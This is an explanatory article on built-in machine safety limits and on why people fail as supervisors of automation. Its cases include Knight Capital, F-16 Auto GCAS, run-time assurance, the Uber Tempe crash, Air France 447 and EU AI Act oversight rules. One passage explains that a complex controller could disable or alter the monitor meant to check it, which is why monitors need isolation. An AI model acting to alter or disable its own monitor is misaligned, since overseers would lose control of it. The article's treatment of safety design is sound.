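In March 2026, TEPCO made 21 flights inside the containment vessel of Fukushima Daiichi's No. 3 reactor, using small drones that could fly over the debris on the floor, and built a 3D map from the video (Kommersant, *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру*, 2026). The images suggest that melted fuel burned a hole up to three metres wide through the bottom of the reactor vessel.

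The Japanese government and TEPCO also plan to give the robots more autonomy. They intend to set up a consortium in 2026 to discuss how AI that controls robots by itself could help with the decommissioning, according to Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. Candidates for development include drones for surveys and arms that cut out pipes. More autonomy could help a robot get through a delay or a lost link. It wouldn't free a stuck robot, and it might take a robot further in before anyone noticed a problem.

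### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A factory arm can lock its joints with brakes when someone presses the emergency stop. A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so if the emergency stop cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person who pressed the button.

As a rough example, suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall replaces the arm in the earlier example and takes one second to fall after the power goes off. At 1.6 metres per second, a person could walk 1.76 metres in the 1.1 seconds it takes the system to react and the robot to fall. The robot moves 0.1 metres before the power cuts out, and its head could land another 1.7 metres away. With the same margins as before, the safe distance comes to 3.76 metres, more than three times the result for the arm. Few factories could keep everyone that far from a robot meant to work alongside them.

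One alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches, kneels or sits down before it turns off its motors. This is much safer if the robot is otherwise working properly. But lowering itself requires a working battery, motors and balance controller, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. Designers have to choose what the stop button does when the robot can't lower itself safely. Cutting the power makes the robot fall, but leaving it on lets a faulty robot keep moving its arms and legs. A four-legged robot with a low body doesn't fall as far, but it can still trap somebody's foot or topple down a staircase.

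Existing standards leave a gap. According to the case for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for personal-care robots does not cover industrial settings.

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". This includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. It was a working draft in June 2025, and in 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). Later stages include a wider vote by national standards bodies.

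Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that development of ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Novanta is a supplier that takes part in the working group. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* gives 9 January 2026 as the start of a parallel European project.

Part 1 covers only the robots themselves. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating them into workplaces, where designers will have to decide how close people may come. The draft of Part 1 also excludes nuclear sites and any setting open to the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid at Fukushima or in a home.

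## What limits can be built into the machine itself?

Many machines have built-in limits that take effect without waiting for a person to notice trouble, because people may notice too late or have no time to act. Ariane 5 failed in three seconds, too quickly for anyone on the ground to save it. When a robot killed a worker at a car plant in 1979, nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. Some limits are only a switch or a timer, while others come with a mathematical proof that holds only under certain conditions.

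### Stops, timers and fences

Someone has to press an emergency-stop button, but a switch on the machine can open the same circuit automatically. Lifts also use a governor, a wheel that turns as the car moves. If the car descends too fast, the governor trips a brake that grips the guide rails, even if the lift's electronics have failed. Lifts, like robot cells, also have interlocks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of doors that can't open while the lift is moving.

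A watchdog timer protects against software that freezes. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that counts down from perhaps 100 milliseconds. When the program is running normally, it resets the counter every 20 milliseconds or so. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the processor or cuts power to the motors. The mower that stops its own blade after a few seconds without a radio signal works the same way. But the timer detects only missed resets, so it won't catch a program that produces wrong results while still resetting the counter on time.

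A geofence is a boundary stored as map coordinates. When a drone's satellite receiver shows that it has reached the boundary, the software makes it hover, land or turn back. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared travels 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres before it stops, so the software has to act at least that far inside the real boundary. The manufacturer can also remove a geofence. In January 2025, the drone maker DJI replaced its built-in no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

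Rockets can't hover, so they carry a flight termination system, which destroys a rocket before it can reach a populated area. For decades an officer on the ground sent the command. On newer rockets such as SpaceX's Falcon 9, on-board computers compare the flight path with preset rules and fire explosive charges automatically if the rocket breaks them. A similar device worked correctly on Ariane 5's first flight, destroying the rocket when its boosters tore loose. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the charges went off but the rocket held together for about 40 more seconds.

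Other limits cap force, time or the number of actions. Some hospital pumps let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. If each press delivers 1 milligram and the pump then doesn't respond to the button for ten minutes, the patient gets at most about 6 milligrams an hour. The pump's designers don't have to predict why somebody might keep pressing. The revised MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and some land mines have to disable themselves after a set period.

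### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in one morning because its trading software had no working limit of this kind. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Knight's router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until they added up to the amount the customer wanted. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest the old function without it. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

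When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too.

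Knight had even set a suitable limit. The account where the unwanted trades piled up was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, counting shares owned and shares owed together. At that morning's average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about one second. But nobody had connected the limit to the router, so orders kept going out and the account reached more than 3,000 times its limit. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and people had to watch it.

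The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. This rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must control these checks themselves, so a customer's trading program can't loosen them. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, also lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

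A broker's checks can't catch trouble that comes from many firms' programs reacting to one another, so exchanges also pause trading automatically. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index during a day normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Much shorter pauses can help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract was followed by a recovery in its price. But a pause can make matters worse. China introduced automatic pauses for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had halted trading on two days. The regulator thought investors had hurried to sell before a pause could lock them in.

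### Run-time assurance

A fixed limit works for dollars or milligrams, but it doesn't work well for a fighter jet's altitude. At 500 feet, a jet may be safe in level flight but about a second from crashing in a dive. The limit has to depend on whether the aircraft can still avoid a crash.

Run-time assurance does this by putting a simple, verified monitor between a complex controller and the machine. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It works in a repeating cycle:

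1. The complex controller issues a command. This controller can be a neural network, a program too large to verify, or a person.
2. The monitor calculates where the command would take the machine, and whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch connects the backup.
4. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or climbing.
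5. Control returns to the complex controller, either as soon as the danger has passed or after a further condition, such as a reset by a person.

The second step is to look ahead, because a failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the backup can still prevent the failure.

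This arrangement greatly reduces what engineers must prove. Airliner regulations limit the probability of the worst failures to about one in a billion per flight hour, and a fleet of 100 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to log a billion hours. With run-time assurance, engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, switch and backup, and they don't have to repeat that work whenever someone updates the complex controller. ASTM International published a standard for using this approach in drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021.

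The backup doesn't always have to be verified either. The monitor can keep the last escape path it checked, and the machine can follow that path if the backup fails to produce a new one.

But several monitors on one machine can conflict. One experimental aircraft system deals with the most critical danger first, so it might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. Run-time assurance also adds parts that can fail or that an attacker could exploit. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the whole job.

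### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies run-time assurance to a human pilot. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

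The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it started to recover, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

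JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That total doesn't include an F-22 pilot the system saved in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They did so because pilots can turn the system off, which removes its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

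To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers ran flight tests in 1995. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before that point, so an automatic pull-up that begins with less time left shouldn't interrupt one. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. Pilots can also select a smaller safety buffer for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

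Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. If it stayed active during a navigation fault, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The original MCAS had no comparable protection against a faulty sensor.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. The laboratory notes elsewhere that the system depends on GPS and a stored map, so it can't avoid other aircraft or unmapped obstacles. It also waits until the last moment to intervene, which leaves little room for errors in the map. The designers accepted this because pilots would not have tolerated an earlier intervention.

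### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function adjusts a machine's commands gradually as it approaches a limit. A sudden 5 g pull-up is acceptable for an aircraft in an emergency, but a warehouse robot that braked sharply whenever it neared a shelf would be hard to use.

The designer first chooses a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region, and negative outside it. The controller then has to satisfy this condition at every moment:

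dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the remaining distance in metres. Driving at speed v reduces the distance at that rate, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. If it starts 2 metres away and always drives at the limit, its distance after t seconds is 2e^(−t) metres. This is about 10 centimetres after 3 seconds, and it never reaches zero.

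A filter between the planner and the motors enforces the limit by choosing the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition. If the planner calls for 1.5 metres per second, the filter leaves the command alone at a distance of 2 metres and reduces it to 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main theorem. A machine that starts in the safe region stays there if its controller always satisfies the condition, provided that h and the controller are mathematically well behaved. Some earlier methods did not allow h to fall at all, which would have kept the robot from approaching the wall even from 50 metres away. The newer condition also helps if something pushes the machine just outside the safe region. There, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the controller has to make h rise again.

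The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Real motors change speed gradually, so distance alone is not a valid barrier. Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. At 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so if the wall is 2 metres away, a collision is certain even though h is still positive. The barrier must therefore include speed, and Hobbs and colleagues use one equivalent to h = 2bd − v², where b is the strongest possible braking, d is the distance and v is the speed. It is positive only if the robot can stop before reaching the wall, which at 2 metres means a speed below 2 metres per second. The protective distance around a factory robot is calculated in a similar way, with a moving person in place of the wall.

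Finding a suitable h is usually the hard part, especially for a machine with many moving parts, but engineers have made the method work on real machines. The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets outsiders upload programs that drive a group of small robots. The staff can't check every program, so a filter of this kind keeps the robots from colliding. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the method to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The cruise control holds the speed the driver has set unless that would bring the car too close to the vehicle in front.

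### Events that nobody can block

Many machines are easier to describe as a series of events than by quantities that change smoothly, such as distance and speed. In 1987, the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of what a supervisor can guarantee about such a machine if the supervisor can block only some of the events.

A factory machine might make one part at a time and drop it onto a tray that holds only one. A worker empties the tray now and then.

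| Event | What happens | Can the supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The idle machine begins a part | Yes |
| Finish | The part drops onto the tray, and the machine is idle again | No |
| Break down | The working machine stops, with no finished part | No |
| Repair | The broken machine becomes idle | Yes |
| Empty | The worker takes the part from the tray | No |

A specification is the set of event sequences that the designer will accept. Ramadge and Wonham call a specification controllable if, after any acceptable sequence so far, every unblockable event that could happen next produces another acceptable sequence. ISO/IEC instead use "controllable" to describe a machine.

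The rule "The machine makes parts and never breaks down" fails this test. It allows the machine to start, but a breakdown can follow, and the supervisor can't block it. The only way to guarantee no breakdowns is never to start the machine. The rule "After a third breakdown, the machine stays off" passes, because the supervisor can block the repair.

The rule "never drop a part onto a full tray" also fails, because if the machine starts while the tray is full, the supervisor can't stop it from finishing. The supervisor can enforce a stricter rule, "never start while the tray is full". This reduces production somewhat, since the worker might have emptied the tray in time. Ramadge and Wonham proved that every specification has a single largest controllable part, so designers can avoid restricting the machine more than necessary. For a machine with a finite number of states, a computer can compute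 this part.

Brokers have to check orders before sending them for the same reason. Once an order reaches an exchange, the broker may be unable to stop the trade, so it can reliably block the order only before sending it.

### What the guarantees need

All these guarantees depend, first, on designers turning the danger into something the machine can measure while it is running. Height, distance and dollars are fairly easy to measure. The morphine pump measures milligrams, but the danger is that the patient will stop breathing. A dose within the limit could still kill someone unusually sensitive to the drug, without the pump detecting anything wrong.

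The guarantee is also proved for a model of the machine, so it holds only if the real machine behaves enough like the model. If the floor is wet and the robot in the earlier example can brake only half as hard as its designers assumed, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. The filter would let it drive at nearly that speed with the wall 2 metres away. Designers can assume the worst braking they think plausible, but the robot will then drive more slowly on dry floors too. The factory machine's list of events is also a model, so the proof doesn't cover an event that nobody listed, such as a part falling off the tray and jamming the machine.

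The backup needs a safe state that it can reach from wherever it takes over. A car can usually stop. A plane can circle while it waits for help, but only until its fuel runs low. Stopping Knight's router at any point in those 45 minutes would have prevented further losses, but it would not have undone the trades already made.

Finally, the complex controller must not be able to alter the monitor. A lift's governor meets this condition because no command from the lift's computer can change how it works. Auto GCAS is a deliberate exception, since the pilot can switch it off. That seems reasonable for a trained pilot who wants to survive, but it would not be for an untested program, which might disable its monitor by accident, for instance by filling up the memory they share. Separate hardware prevents this fault, but engineers still have to verify the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues point out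 that a second monitor to check the first would need checking too. Simplex designers therefore try to keep the monitor and the backup simple enough to verify directly.

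## Why do people fail as supervisors of automation?

The F-16's automatic pull-up takes over when the pilot fails, but in far more machines a person watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Boeing counted on pilots to correct MCAS in this way. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s and have found that even skilled, motivated people are often bad at it.

### The ironies of automation

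Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from cockpits.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be difficult, and nobody chose them to form a sensible job. They usually consist of watching the automatic system and taking over if something goes wrong.

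Taking over requires manual skill. To raise the temperature of a vessel from 80 to 90 degrees, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature rises smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so someone who ran the plant by hand for ten years and then watched a computer do it for five may start to overshoot again. Something in the plant has probably also failed by the time they take over, so if the temperature swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged an adjustment.

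Supervisors also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation, and has to either act on very little information or spend time finding out more.

People can't watch an automated system attentively for long. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

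Feedback can make a slow failure harder to notice. If a cooling pipe gradually clogs, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further each hour and the temperature stays at 90 degrees. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb. An operator who watched only the temperature would see no sign of trouble until then. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the controls for unusual movements too, and to fail obviously.

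If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or takes more factors into account, its supervisor can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why the supervisor's judgement should override the computer's.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure can develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. People can handle slower failures if they practise, either by controlling the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to cover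 general strategies as well as particular responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job.

The paper reports no new experiment, but psychologists have since tested several of its claims. Its advice about practice is easier to follow in a plant than on a passenger flight.

### Watching a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor automation that usually works. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

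The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. This held even when its reliability was constantly low, so participants were not simply responding to how good the machine was. Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency.

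In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This suggests that people neglect the automated task partly because other tasks compete for their attention. The result doesn't refute the half-hour limit, since each session lasted only 30 minutes and real failures may be months apart.

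Bainbridge warned against deliberately adding computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Airport security uses a less harmful version of the idea. Its X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, which gives screeners something to find without making the scanner less reliable.

### Missing problems and following bad advice

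*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, over other available evidence. It leads to *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. It also leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a flight simulator in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map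 were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert when the students should have acted, and on the other six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
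| Overall score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, though people who cite the experiment as a warning often leave this out. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 events where the aid failed. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. Even a more reliable aid might not be worth having if the errors it caused were much more serious than the ones it prevented.

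The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. A warning that a machine is imperfect may therefore change people's opinion of it without changing how often they check it.

Experienced professionals make the same errors as students on a simple simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study of pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When the warning display falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

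The problem extends to medical AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and used no real patients, but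 the doctors had the kind of training employers usually offer as a safeguard and were free to ignore the advice.

### Which countermeasures helped?

Skitka's group tested several remedies on another 144 students, who did the same tasks with the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation. The researchers also trained the students in one of three ways, telling them that they could check the aid, that they must check it, or that people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two particular kinds of error.

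Only the training about over-reliance made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who were told only that they could check. The training did not reduce errors of omission, probably because in those cases there was no recommendation to prompt a check.

Neither the "Verify" label nor a second person helped. The experiment was a hard test of working in pairs because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, but co-pilots in real cockpits have other work too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's result fits this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the trained students still followed more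 than 40% of the wrong recommendations.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below combines the software's record with video of the driver, both from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

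| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, and assumes it is static | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, static | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down; the road ahead is now straight |
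| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, static | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
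| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so each time the software treated her as static or predicted that she would travel along the lane like normal traffic. It could have predicted her path across the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

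Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision after the delay, the software would slow it only gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency would have about halved the impact speed.

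The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that a standard car would have avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

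This left the safety driver as the main protection. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section of road, or about two seconds before the impact. The driver was streaming a television show on the phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber's rules required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The company had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had stopped sending a second employee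 in each car.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, brake in emergencies without the delay, and allow for people crossing anywhere. It also left Volvo's safety systems on, put a second person back in the car, and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to 39 minutes of television, but Skitka's results are a reason for caution about whether a second person also helps to spot a gauge reading that no alert has flagged.

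### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, but the two co-pilots at the controls were not ignoring the aircraft. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, which removed the automatic protection against stalling.

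Flight 447 was still flying normally, and the pilots could have kept it that way by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power for the minute or so it took the readings to recover. Instead, the pilot at the controls rolled the aircraft too much from side to side and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its angle of attack was too steep for the wings to hold it up. It then fell for about three and a half minutes with the nose still up, and all 228 people on board died. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft's last recorded rate of descent was 10,912 feet per minute.

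The autopilot's disconnection was obvious, as Bainbridge recommended, but the reason for it wasn't. The pilots had to fly by hand, at high altitude and in turbulence, while working out which instruments to believe. AVweb quotes the BEA's finding that the pilots' cooperation and their attempts to understand the situation broke down together within a minute. The aircraft did not directly display its angle of attack, and the stall warning was misleading because it stopped when the measured airspeed fell very low. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

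There was a memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed, the kind of well-practised response that Bainbridge thought could buy time. But the co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, nearly all the events that the BEA identified were matters of crew training and expectations.

The driver in Tempe had a clear view and a simple remedy but wasn't looking. A camera that checked attention would not have helped the pilots, who were looking but didn't understand what had happened and had little recent practice at handling it.

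### Can a law require effective oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that sort job applications or assess people's credit. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
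- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

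These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The experiments support some of these requirements better than others. In Skitka's study, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The two-person rule is more promising than the pairing used in that study, because people who check separately are less likely to assume that somebody else has looked. But Article 14 doesn't specify how often overseers must catch an error, so a company could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button and still have staff who approve nearly everything.

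In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. The policies may then make matters worse by legitimising the algorithms. For example, an agency can defend a flawed tool for deciding who gets benefits by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision, even if the caseworker can't realistically tell when the tool is wrong.

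Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, but the process would be slow, and an agency might keep using an unaided human process that makes more errors than the algorithm would.

Oversight can also affect who takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Air France 447 is one of the paper's main cases.

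Tempe fits the idea only partly. The safety driver had real control over the car and gave it up to watch television. But Uber had switched off the backup brakes, built in the one-second delay and removed the second employee. In 2019, a prosecutor decided the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### When oversight can work

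Human oversight can still work. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the fatal one worked out how to stop MCAS and landed safely. In *Human-controllable AI*, a chapter on "meaningful human control", a term used in the debate over autonomous weapons, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that people control a system only if they understand it, have enough time to make an informed choice, and can change the outcome through that choice. A formal right to operate the system is not enough. The accidents suggest that people also need recent practice.

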